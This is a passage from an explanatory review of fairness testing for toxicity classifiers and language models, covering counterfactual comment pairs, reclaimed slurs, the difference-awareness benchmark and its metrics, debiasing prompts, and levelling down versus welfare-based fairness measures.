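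However, these swaps all start from a comment about a marginalised group and aim to remove the reference to that group. Fryer and colleagues avoided the reverse direction so that the language model would not generate abuse, but the rule is most doubtful there, because a reverse swap can turn "That's so straight" into "That's so gay". They also did not test race, where Garg and colleagues show that replacing the marginalised group can be a problem too, since a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic when it mentions "white power". The annotators were three of Fryer and colleagues' own researchers.

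Checking the pairs makes the gaps easier to interpret. In 48 pairs that the annotators had approved, Perspective's toxicity score fell by 0.25 on average when the language model removed references to people who are not straight. Both versions deserved the same label, so that difference is hard to defend.

Garg and colleagues applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments during training, but this did not confine its effect to those comments as they had wanted. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned to treat the identity terms almost as synonyms in toxic comments too.

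The rule also leaves a gap in testing, because a tester who uses only harmless comments would never compare "All Muslims are vermin" with "All Christians are vermin", though both deserve a high score. Such a tester could not have found the missed hostility towards women that Wang and Song reported. And the rule needs a label that separates harmful text from harmless text, which sentiment analysis does not provide.

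### Asking people which pairs should match

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used crowdworkers' judgments instead of a rule, asking whether a moderation system should treat the two comments in a pair similarly. A majority of the nine workers said yes for 97.5% of 240 pairs made by swapping words for men and women, Christians and Muslims, or Black and white people. Asymmetric counterfactuals therefore seem rare among simple swaps like these.

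Pairs that should not get the same score were more common in a wider pool, which included language-model rewrites and swaps between different kinds of group. A majority wanted equal treatment for only 78.8% of 500 pairs from this pool. Some of the remaining pairs were failed rewrites. In others, the swap changed the tone, as when "You boys don't go fishing" became "You Hindus don't go fishing", which can sound mocking.

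Dorner and colleagues then trained a classifier on about 5,500 human judgments to find unsuitable pairs. At its standard setting, it found only 28.6% of them. A toxicity classifier trained on the filtered pairs was not clearly better than one trained on all the pairs, either in accuracy or in treating suitable pairs equally. The researchers suggest that the filter missed too many unsuitable pairs, and that most pairs were suitable to begin with.

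Human judgment is still the best of these methods because it addresses whether two texts should get the same score. But it is expensive and depends on whom the researchers ask. Dorner and colleagues warn that their workers often disagreed, were mostly American and were not the people most affected by moderation errors. They mention the option of requiring equal scores whenever at least one person considers unequal scores unfair. That would protect dissenting views but would probably also reintroduce many asymmetric pairs.

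### Filtering pairs by how likely a sentence is

A language model can estimate how likely a sentence is, and one research group has used this to guess whether a swap changes the meaning. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, and *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) tested it with stronger classifiers.

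They used GPT-2, an early language model that predicts each word from the words before it. Adding up the logarithms of those predictions gives the likelihood of the whole sentence:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The researchers replaced the group named in each post with others from a list of 77 terms and kept a swapped version only if it was at least as likely as the original. They then applied logit pairing to the remaining pairs. For example, a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their own countries would still be hateful with "Hispanics" in place of "Mexicans" but would lose its meaning with "women", so the filter should keep the first swap and drop the second.

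To check that likelihood captures something about meaning, the researchers selected 500 posts from the social network Gab in which the original group was the most likely of all the groups. Annotators who saw each post with the group removed picked the right one from four options 75% of the time, so these posts contain strong clues. In a harder test, closer to what the filter has to do, annotators chose which of two replacement groups better preserved the hate speech and the likelihood of the sentence. They agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers themselves were the annotators in both tests.

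The 2021 study used posts from Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront to compare the filter with the rule of using only non-hateful posts. F1 measures accuracy, accounting for both missed hate speech and false alarms. The gaps are differences between logits, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

| Training | F1, Gab | Gap on template pairs, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Gap on template pairs, Stormfront |
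|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3 | 1.99 | 78.5 | 1.16 |
| Logit pairing, non-hateful posts only | 70.0 | 1.98 | 77.6 | 0.98 |
| Logit pairing, likelihood filter | 73.3 | 0.87 | 82.0 | 0.53 |

The filter did better on every measure in the table. The template pairs, such as "You are a kind Muslim" with the group changed, should get equal scores, so a smaller score gap is an improvement.

The results for stereotyped sentences are much harder to interpret. The 2020 paper predicted larger gaps for them, on the grounds that swapping the group in a stereotype changes its meaning. Instead, the filtered model had an average gap of 0.04, the smallest of the five models. The 2021 paper used sentences from the same collection, and its filtered models again had the smallest gaps, but it counted smaller gaps as better. The 2020 paper suggests that its result arose partly because stereotypes are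 not always hateful. That is true, and where neither version is hateful, both deserve a low score, so nobody can judge these gaps without first labelling both versions.

More fundamentally, likelihood reflects how often people write something. A common stereotype is not necessarily harmful, and a rare sentence can be just as hateful as a common one. "Quakers are vermin" is probably less likely than "Muslims are vermin", if only because people seldom write about Quakers, so the filter would drop this swap even though both sentences deserve the same high score. It would presumably also drop a swap from "Muslims fast during Ramadan" to "Lutherans fast during Ramadan", even though neither sentence is hateful.

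Losing some useful pairs may not matter much, but keeping a bad one is worse. The filter can keep bad pairs because it only drops versions that are less likely than the original. If the original post is "That's so gay", the version with "straight" is presumably less likely, so the filter drops it. If the original is "That's so straight", the version with "gay" is more likely, so the filter keeps it, and training pushes the two scores together. As with the rule about harmless comments, the filter's success depends on the harmless version being rare in the data.

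Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues acknowledge that they use GPT-2's bias, since a model that has learned stereotypes can recognise them. This is clever, but it limits the filter to stereotypes that were common in GPT-2's training data. The filter might not distinguish a new insult, or one common only in a small country, from an ordinary sentence.

### Reclaimed slurs

The same text can need different labels if it contains a reclaimed slur, a word long used to demean a group that some of its members now use among themselves out of pride or friendship. All five commercial services in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues tended to flag such uses wrongly.

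In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or the anti-gay f-word. Annotators who were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women read posts containing a slur for their own community. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report it if its author belonged to that community, and if the author did not.

This amounts to a counterfactual pair with identical texts. A classifier that sees only the text gives both texts the same score, so the score gap is always zero, but the classifier is wrong about one of them whenever their correct answers differ.

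The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The average distance was 0.30 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group and 0.22 when they assumed the author did not, so Perspective's scores were closer to how annotators judged posts by outsiders. The difference was largest for the n-word, at 0.42 and 0.14. For the b-word, the distance was slightly smaller when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. The comparison treats Perspective's score as a probability, which is disputed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such different results for the three words.

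Giving the classifier the author's identity would not solve the whole problem, because members of the same group disagree. The annotators' agreement on whether to report a group member's post was between 0.17 and 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough, because only six to nine people judged each slur and the researchers recruited them through networks for people in AI, but they suggest that many posts have no single right score.

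A website could try to guess whether the author belongs to the group. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting reclaimed slurs, describes a system that uses a tweet and its author's profile to guess whether the author is LGBTQ+. On Italian and Spanish posts, it did about as well as a strong system without this step. Even if it worked better, many people would object to a website guessing their sexual orientation, and the system would do little for those who keep theirs private. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) suggests that the training data is part of the problem, because models trained mostly on outsiders' posts may overgeneralise from the slurs and fail to account for how group members use them.

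The speaker's identity can also matter when the text contains no slur. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that language models refused jokes told by privileged people up to 67.5% more often than the same jokes with the identities swapped, and counts this as unfairness. That is reasonable for jokes that have nothing to do with identity. But the study also used jokes that disparage groups, and many people think it matters whether the person telling such a joke belongs to the group. If they are right, a good model should produce some of this difference.

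### Tests of moderation systems built from language models

Many websites are replacing Perspective with language models that read a written policy and decide whether a post violates it. In principle, the policy could explain when the same words deserve different treatment. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with the same 300 posts, comparing four systems built for moderation with four general-purpose language models, none of them among the strongest available in late 2026.

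The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority label was poor, ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 on a similar scale where 0 is chance, and it was lowest for the n-word. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not posts like these. A system that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

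Some of this disagreement may come from the test itself. The annotators were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only described the task. Adding definitions to the prompt helped four systems, but it made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the definitions lowered the average estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang attribute the improvement to a general drop in scores rather than a better understanding of the posts. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the model distinguished them from derogatory ones to some extent, but it also became more likely to miss real abuse.

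Chance and Chang compare each decision with a human label, so they don't need to assume that any two posts should get the same result. Most tests based on pairs still make that assumption. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) requires a model's output to stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes, and treats violations as "fairness bugs". That works for many tasks, but it would count a hate speech detector as faulty for distinguishing "That's so gay" from "That's so straight".

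Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) make a limited exception in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a small model that combines the scores of existing safety classifiers. To test it, they wrote many versions of each text for different groups, gave every version the original's label and measured how much the scores varied within each set. Their training method reduced this variance by 66% for hate and 62% for violence.

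They knew that some copied labels would be wrong, so they had a language model look for unsuitable swaps and then checked the results by hand. For example, asking for "a cool LGBTQ+ bar" is harmless, but asking for "a cool straight bar" might suggest a wish to exclude people. They removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts, or roughly 0.3%. People rejected about 21% of the pairs in the wider pool that Dorner and colleagues tested.

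The difference need not mean that Sturman and colleagues overlooked thousands of bad pairs. They wrote many of their prompts with a blank that any group's name could fill, and compared groups within a category, such as one religion with another. But their check looked mainly for swaps that made no sense in context, and a swap that makes sense can still change how hurtful a sentence is. They also report each group's average score separately for safe and unsafe texts, which prevents false alarms about a group from cancelling out missed attacks on it.

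Language models have made such pairs much easier to produce. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), one method had a language model find the group in a post and choose a replacement, which produced 15,175 new posts. Another had the model choose the replacement from a fixed list, which produced 21,562. These posts may read more naturally than ones made by simple word swaps, but even a fluent post can deserve a different label from the original.

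Moderation systems disagree on how to label the same sentence. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on sentences that combine a group with a hateful phrase. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender and sexual orientation than about attacks based on education, class or shared interests. They also differed widely on statements about Christians. Hate speech rules such as Facebook's do not protect every kind of group, so some systems may not count an attack on people with little education as hate speech.

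## Testing whether language models know when to treat groups differently

A test made only of pairs that deserve the same score cannot show whether a model recognises when to treat groups differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them the same. Wang makes a similar argument, without a test, in *Identities are not Interchangeable*.

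### Factual and value-based questions

Four of the sets are factual, covering religion in different countries, American occupations, American law and grounds for asylum. One question asks which group was overrepresented by more than 10% among social and human service assistants in 2020, relative to its share of the workforce. The options are white people, Black people and neither. According to official labour statistics, the answer is Black people. If the options include Asian people instead of Black people, the answer is "neither".

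The other four sets are value-based. Their questions are about which of two assumptions is more harmful, which of two phrases is more harmful, whether an occupation should recruit more members of some group, and who may take part in a cultural practice. One question is about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet, a feathered Native American headdress, in a costume contest with a cash prize. According to the answer key, a white American should avoid wearing it, but a member of the Lakota tribe need not. If the costume is a tiara, the keyed answer is that both should feel free to wear it.

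A wrong answer to the occupation question means the model either lacks a fact or doesn't state it, while a wrong answer to the war bonnet question may only reflect different values. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, arguing that existing tests often conflate factual correctness with fairness.

Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out another common type of test, which compares how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Such a test does not specify whether the answers should reflect the jobs people have or the jobs they would have in a fairer world, so there is no way to tell whether the two completions should differ.

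### Contested judgements in the answer key

The main objection to the value-based questions is that their answer key reflects one side of a dispute over values. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to bring Black Americans, white Americans or neither into work as management analysts. The keyed answer is Black Americans, because the job pays well and their share of it is less than three quarters of their share of the workforce. Someone who thinks employers should never favour a race would answer "neither" every time and get all 1,000 questions of this kind wrong. The score would not distinguish this person from someone who doesn't know who works as a management analyst.

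Wang and colleagues reply that any test of values has to state its values openly, and theirs does. For this set, the stated value is that affirmative action is necessary to correct past discrimination in employment. People who disagree can leave the set out, which is partly why the researchers advise against averaging the eight results. They add that even someone who rejects the value can use the set to learn how a model behaves. They also tried to keep to clearer cases. For example, they ask whether a Hindu or a Christian should get a paid invitation to speak about their personal experience of yoga's religious side, rather than asking who may practise yoga.

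This is a reasonable defence of publishing the set, but it changes what the score means. On affirmative action, the benchmark measures how often a model agrees with a policy, so "difference awareness" is a misleading name. The researchers also cite a study that links opposition to affirmative action with prejudice, but this will not persuade opponents and would not show that they are wrong. The two sets about harm are less partisan, but they assume that repeating a stereotype does more harm than going against one, and the evidence for that is mixed.

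The affirmative action set also has a technical weakness. In every question where different treatment is correct, the job pays more than 1.25 times the median wage, and in every question where the same treatment is correct, it pays less than 0.85 times the median. A model could therefore get a perfect score by favouring the minoritised group whenever a job pays well, without knowing whether that group is underrepresented in it.

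### What earlier benchmarks reward

Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models to see how many require a model to recognise group differences. They report that a model that ignores these differences could pass 32 of them. Their detailed list shows that the 32 are parts of benchmarks and come from 30 of the 37 papers, but the share is about four fifths either way. The list includes Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentiment test. Only three benchmarks both require the model to recognise a difference and make clear whether their questions are about facts or values.

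The other benchmarks are still useful where equal treatment is right, but a good result on them doesn't prove fairness in general. The review also excludes hate speech detection because narrower models often do it, so the figure of 32 doesn't apply to tests of toxicity classifiers.

### The two measures

A model can answer each question with either of two groups or a statement that both are the same. The letters in this table stand for the number of times a model gives each answer.

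| The question calls for | Picks the right group | Picks the other group | Answers "both the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different treatment | A | B | C |

| The question calls for | Picks one group | Picks the other group | Answers "both the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same treatment | D | E | F |

The right answers are A and F. Wang and colleagues define difference awareness as the share of real differences that the model gets right:

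$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}$$

Contextual awareness measures whether the model differentiates only when it should:

$$\text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores about one third on each. The four invented models below each answer 1,000 questions of each kind.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
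| Moderate | 600 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Eager | 900 | 50 | 50 | 350 | 350 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Always "the same" | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Undefined |
| Almost always "the same" | 10 | 0 | 990 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The eager model finds more of the real differences than the moderate one, but it also wrongly picks a group on 700 questions. The model that always answers "both the same" has a DiffAware of 0 divided by 1,000, which is zero. Its CtxtAware is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, because the model never picks a group. It still answers half the questions correctly, and it would get a perfect score on a test that counts any gap as a fault.

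The last model shows why neither measure is enough alone. It picks a group only ten times and is always correct, so it gets a perfect CtxtAware score, but it misses 99% of the real differences.

CtxtAware also leaves out B. If the moderate model picked the wrong group 400 times instead of 100 and never answered "both the same" to those questions, its CtxtAware would still be 0.75, even though its mistakes might include choosing Lakota people as the group that should avoid wearing a Lakota headdress. Wang and colleagues mention several alternatives, including subtracting B from A in the first formula, which would penalise these mistakes.

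### Results for ten models from 2024 and two from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o were the fairest on two older tests, one about stereotypes and the other made up of Tamkin and colleagues' decision scenarios. Both models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those tests, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure of the new benchmark.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), the researchers' account for general readers, says that a model scoring 0.75 treats groups the same in 25% of the cases that call for a difference. This is true of DiffAware scores only if the model never picks the wrong group, and CtxtAware measures something else.

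Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores. This is weak evidence because there were only ten models, but it suggests that greater ability alone may not solve the problem.

Newer models still miss many differences. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) asked models a sample of the questions in 22 formats, which varied the labels on the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows the lowest and highest DiffAware across the formats for the two most advanced models tested.

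| Question set | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Religion by country | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Occupations | 0.85–0.90 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Law | 0.75–0.79 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Asylum | 0.46–0.68 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Harmful assumptions | 0.14–0.40 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Harmful phrases | 0.26–0.55 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Affirmative action | 0.70–0.88 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.47–0.61 | 0.68–0.85 |

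Even in its best format, GPT-5.5 exceeded 0.80 on only two of the eight sets. On harmful assumptions, it missed most of the differences in the answer key but almost never treated groups differently when it should not have (its CtxtAware was at least 0.96).

The low scores on religion are harder to interpret because they may reflect gaps in factual knowledge, which have little to do with fairness. A model may not have learned whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the higher percentage of Christians in 2010, and "roughly equal" is a natural answer when that information is missing.

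### The effect of debiasing prompts

When a prompt makes a model abandon a correct answer, ignorance cannot explain the change. Wang and colleagues added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to the questions and tested three of the larger models. One prompt is a request for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. Another, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, is a warning that it is illegal to consider protected characteristics.

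The prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, though much more on the value-based sets than on the factual ones. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might, after such a prompt, answer that neither women nor men were. The exception was asylum, where DiffAware tended to rise. The researchers suspect that the prompts made the models more likely to answer that one group had a case for asylum, instead of denying it to both.

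A lower score on the value-based sets is not always a failure, because a model told that considering race is illegal may be following instructions when it stops recommending affirmative action. The factual results are better evidence that the prompts do harm, since an instruction to be fair does not make a false statement about the workforce true. The kind of warning that shrank unwanted gaps in Tamkin and colleagues' test can therefore also remove a justified distinction.

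Prompts that encourage models to recognise differences have the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues tried three, including one that explains that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. The prompts raised DiffAware on the value-based sets but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also began to differentiate when they should not.

### Equal treatment as a shortcut

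A model that answers "both the same" too often may be unable to recognise differences between groups, or it may have the ability but not use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* To answer a question from the benchmark, a model has to work out whether the groups differ in a relevant way and what follows from that. The researchers propose that models avoid this task by defaulting to equal treatment, much as people replace a hard question with an easier one.

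Their method has two steps. In the first, the model receives two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberties for everyone and the other about arranging inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. It selects the one that applies, answering "liberty" if the groups should get the same treatment and "difference" if not. In the second step, it answers the original question.

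The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four value-based sets. They left out the factual sets because a wrong answer there may come from missing knowledge. They compared their two-stage method with four others, in which the model answered directly, answered again after a debiasing prompt, read the two principles without the extra step, or saw two worked examples from the same question set. The two-stage method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. It beat reading the principles alone in all but two combinations, so the wording of the principles does not fully explain the improvement.

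However, DiffAware leaves out the questions where groups should be treated the same. This table averages the published results over the ten models and adds accuracy on all the questions.

| Question set | DiffAware, direct | DiffAware, debiasing prompts | DiffAware, two-stage | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 29% | 40% |
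| Harmful phrases | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 65% | 64% |

On the two sets about harm, the method improved both accuracy and DiffAware, though average accuracy on harmful assumptions is still below the 50% that a model would get by always answering "both the same". On affirmative action and cultural appropriation, accuracy hardly changed because the models found more of the real differences but made about as many new mistakes on questions that called for equal treatment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff.

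The debiasing column shows that the earlier finding also holds for newer models. The prompts lowered DiffAware in 33 of the 40 combinations, and for GPT-5.6-Luna on affirmative action it fell from 0.77 to 0.25. These figures average three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeats the question, so asking for less bias may have a larger effect than they show.

### Evidence from inside the models

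Zhang and colleagues looked for further evidence of a shortcut in the neurons, or small computing units, of the seven models they could examine. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the label "difference" and once with "liberty", and noted which neurons became more active with each label. Then they switched some neurons off to see what changed, a method called ablation.

Switching off the "difference" neurons reduced DiffAware on the affirmative action set by an average of 17.11%, compared with the same model when it had the correct label. Switching off the "equality" neurons reduced the share of correct answers to equal-treatment questions by 34.89%. In percentage points, the drops were 14.2 and 20.4. Switching off equal numbers of random neurons reduced the scores by only 1.4 and 0.4 points, so the "difference" and "equality" neurons do affect the answers.

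It is less certain whether they show a shortcut. In six of the seven models, the "equality" neurons were the more active ones on over 70% of the questions when the models answered directly. These neurons were also fewer and more often active together, which the researchers take as a sign that equal treatment is the easier rule to apply. This fits their theory, but a model could represent a simple rule compactly without using it in place of a harder one. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a model that can reason at length might depend less on a shortcut.

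### When models find too many differences

The two-stage method often fails at its first step. On affirmative action, eight of the ten models chose "difference" for more than 96% of the questions, although that answer was right for only half. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models taking the shortcut in the first step instead of the second. If so, the shortcut has also changed, because these models now assume a difference instead of equality.

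To see how much the first step matters, the researchers replaced the models' labels with the correct ones. Average accuracy on affirmative action rose from 55% to 77%, so choosing the principle was a large part of the difficulty there. On the two sets about harm, correct labels made little difference to the final answers, and wrong labels sometimes did just as well. For example, with Qwen3-8B on harmful phrases, DiffAware was 0.05 with correct labels and 0.11 with wrong ones. The models evidently do not always use the label they are given, which makes it harder to argue that the gains come from separating the two steps.

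*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency by asking models only whether a question required them to recognise a difference between groups. Llama-3-8B answered yes 88.6% of the time, although yes was right for about half of the questions. It got 11.3% of the equal-treatment questions right, with refusals counted as wrong. So a model that misses differences when answering questions can still report too many when asked whether any exist.

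The researchers then trained the model on explanations written by a stronger model. Together with a later repair stage, this training raised overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%, and accuracy on equal-treatment questions to 72.6%. But the first round of training made some explanations more harmful. For example, one question asked whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The untrained model gave a wrong but harmless answer, that only qualifications should count. After that round, the model correctly said yes but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

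The repair stage trained the model on safer explanations and reduced such cases from 435 to 119. The repair examples came from the same test questions that the researchers used to count the cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions. A classifier that returns only a number would hide this problem, because nobody would see the reason for its score.

### From multiple-choice answers to scores

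A model's answers to these questions may not predict how it scores text as a classifier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice results do not necessarily carry over to other uses, and they recommend using their scores to compare models rather than as absolute grades.

A DiffAware score from a single format is unreliable, even for comparing models. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware on affirmative action ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 depending on the format, and the ranking of models changed greatly from one format to another. For a typical model and question set, the format explained about 90% of the variation in DiffAware. That percentage compares formats only with repeated runs of the same model, so it does not mean that format matters more than the choice of model.

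The task also differs. One question in the benchmark asks which is more harmful, "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans." or the same joke about Europeans. The model gets both versions and has to compare them, while a toxicity classifier usually gets one comment at a time. A model could correctly choose the joke about Africans and still give the two jokes the same score when it rates them separately.

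The equal-treatment half of this set is also too easy to be of much use for evaluating moderation. It consists of harmless sentences about people, such as a description of an actress alongside one of a singer. Like other tests limited to harmless text, it cannot measure whether a model treats equally vicious attacks on different groups alike. The benchmark leaves out reclaimed slurs as well.

Pan and colleagues went beyond multiple choice by asking 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, public policy and education, and their training raised the share of appropriate answers from 39.8% to 77.5%. But giving advice also differs from scoring text. A closer test would have a classifier score the two jokes separately and check which score is higher. The answer key specifies which joke is worse, so testers would know which should score higher without having to decide exactly how much higher.

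## Metrics that give priority to the worse-off group

A developer can close a gap between two groups by making a classifier better for the worse-off group or worse for the other one. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the second method "levelling down" when it helps no one. A metric that measures only the gap cannot distinguish levelling down from a real improvement. Other metrics can, because they measure how each group fares and give most weight to the group that fares worst, or to a group with a history of disadvantage.

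### How levelling down closes a gap

Suppose a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about a privileged group, A, and 15% of those about a minoritised group, B. The developer is considering three changes, none of which affects how many toxic comments the classifier misses.

| Change | A's rate | B's rate | Gap | Worst rate | A's rate plus twice B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
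| Help B only | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Harm A only | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Help both | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

Harming A leaves the same gap as helping B, and a smaller gap than helping both groups. But harming A triples the wrongful removals of comments about A and prevents none of those about B.

The last two columns rank the options more sensibly, with helping B first, helping both groups second and harming A last. They differ only in how they compare harming A with changing nothing. The worst rate is 15% in both cases, while the weighted sum rises from 35 to 45 when A is harmed. A developer who relies on the worst rate therefore needs a second measure, such as the average, to break ties.

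Garg and colleagues' placeholder model levelled down in one of their example pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, their ordinary model would remove only "Some people are gay", while the placeholder model would also remove "Some people are straight".

Developers seldom make the better-off group worse off on purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a requirement of equal rates doesn't specify what the shared rate should be, so both groups could have a rate of 5% or 15%. Developers then usually pick the most accurate of the models that are equal enough. The way to equalise rates that loses the least accuracy is to reverse the decisions the classifier is least sure about in both groups, in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off one. Bringing the worse-off group all the way up to the better-off group's level would mean reversing decisions that are more likely to be right.

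Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first reclassifies some borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low-risk. This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

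To see whether ordinary tools behave this way, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between men and women narrowed because one group's results improved and the other's got worse. This alone does not prove levelling down, since the loss might have been necessary for the gain. So they used census data about income to test a different requirement, a minimum rate of favourable predictions for every group. As they raised the minimum, the lower group's rate climbed until it reached the other group's, and then both rose together. Neither group had to lose favourable predictions, although overall accuracy fell. They tested this only on the training data, so the result shows that the approach is possible but not how well it works on new cases.

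Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the use of a gap as a warning sign but object to choosing models by it. They also criticize the way researchers report results, because a single figure for the gap does not show whether anyone gained.

Levelling down has defenders in some settings. While same-sex couples were fighting for the right to marry, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the matter, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Taking from the better-off can also be fair when a resource is scarce, as with a college's sports budget, but correct decisions about harmless comments are not scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer might deliberately worsen a model for a company's most profitable customers to force the company to fix it for everyone. A gap metric would undermine that protest, because the company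 would see a gap of zero and could conclude that nothing was left to fix.

Philosophers call this general problem the levelling down objection. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for three people in an overloaded lifeboat to drown together than for one to die and two to survive. Few egalitarians accept this, since most also value people's welfare. A developer who picks models by the gap alone therefore applies a stricter egalitarianism than most egalitarian philosophers would defend, probably without meaning to.

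### Social welfare functions

The worst rate and the weighted sum are both simple cases of a social welfare function, which economists use to turn the wellbeing of everyone affected by a decision into one number. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose it as a general way to build fairness into automated decisions. The decision-maker chooses the decisions d that give the highest value of

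$$W\bigl(U_1(d), U_2(d), \ldots, U_n(d)\bigr)$$

where U_i is the benefit or harm to person i, and W expresses how much weight each person's benefit should get. Limits on money or staff restrict which decisions are possible.

For the toxicity classifier, with r_A and r_B for the two rates of wrongful flagging, three possible functions are:

$$W_{\text{worst}} = -\max(r_A, r_B) \qquad W_{\text{weighted}} = -(r_A + 2r_B) \qquad W_{\text{squares}} = -(r_A^2 + r_B^2)$$

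The minus signs are there because wrongful flags are harms. Squaring the rates gives priority to the worse-off group without specifying which group that is, because a reduction from 15% to 14% counts for more than one from 5% to 4%. The sum of squares is 250 at the start, 50 after helping B, 450 after harming A and 68 after helping both. Squaring the rates resembles prioritarianism, the philosophical view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The worst-rate function considers only the worst-off group. Setting a minimum rate for every group corresponds to a third view, that what matters is whether everyone has enough.

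All three functions improve or stay the same when one group gains and the other loses nothing. The gap, however, can get worse. If A's rate falls from 5% to 4% while B's stays at 15%, the gap grows. A developer who adopts the framework can still level down, because Chen and Hooker allow for cases in which reducing inequality is the overriding goal, and the gap itself could then serve as W.

They claim that maximising welfare tends to promote equity across all groups, so nobody has to decide which groups to protect. In their example, a bank might favour poorer applicants because a loan does more for them, and this could reduce bias against minorities as a side effect. They also report that welfare maximisation improved parity between groups in a simple case study. But the argument depends on knowing how much each person gains or loses. A bank has its applicants' financial records, but someone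 testing a toxicity classifier usually has only the text.

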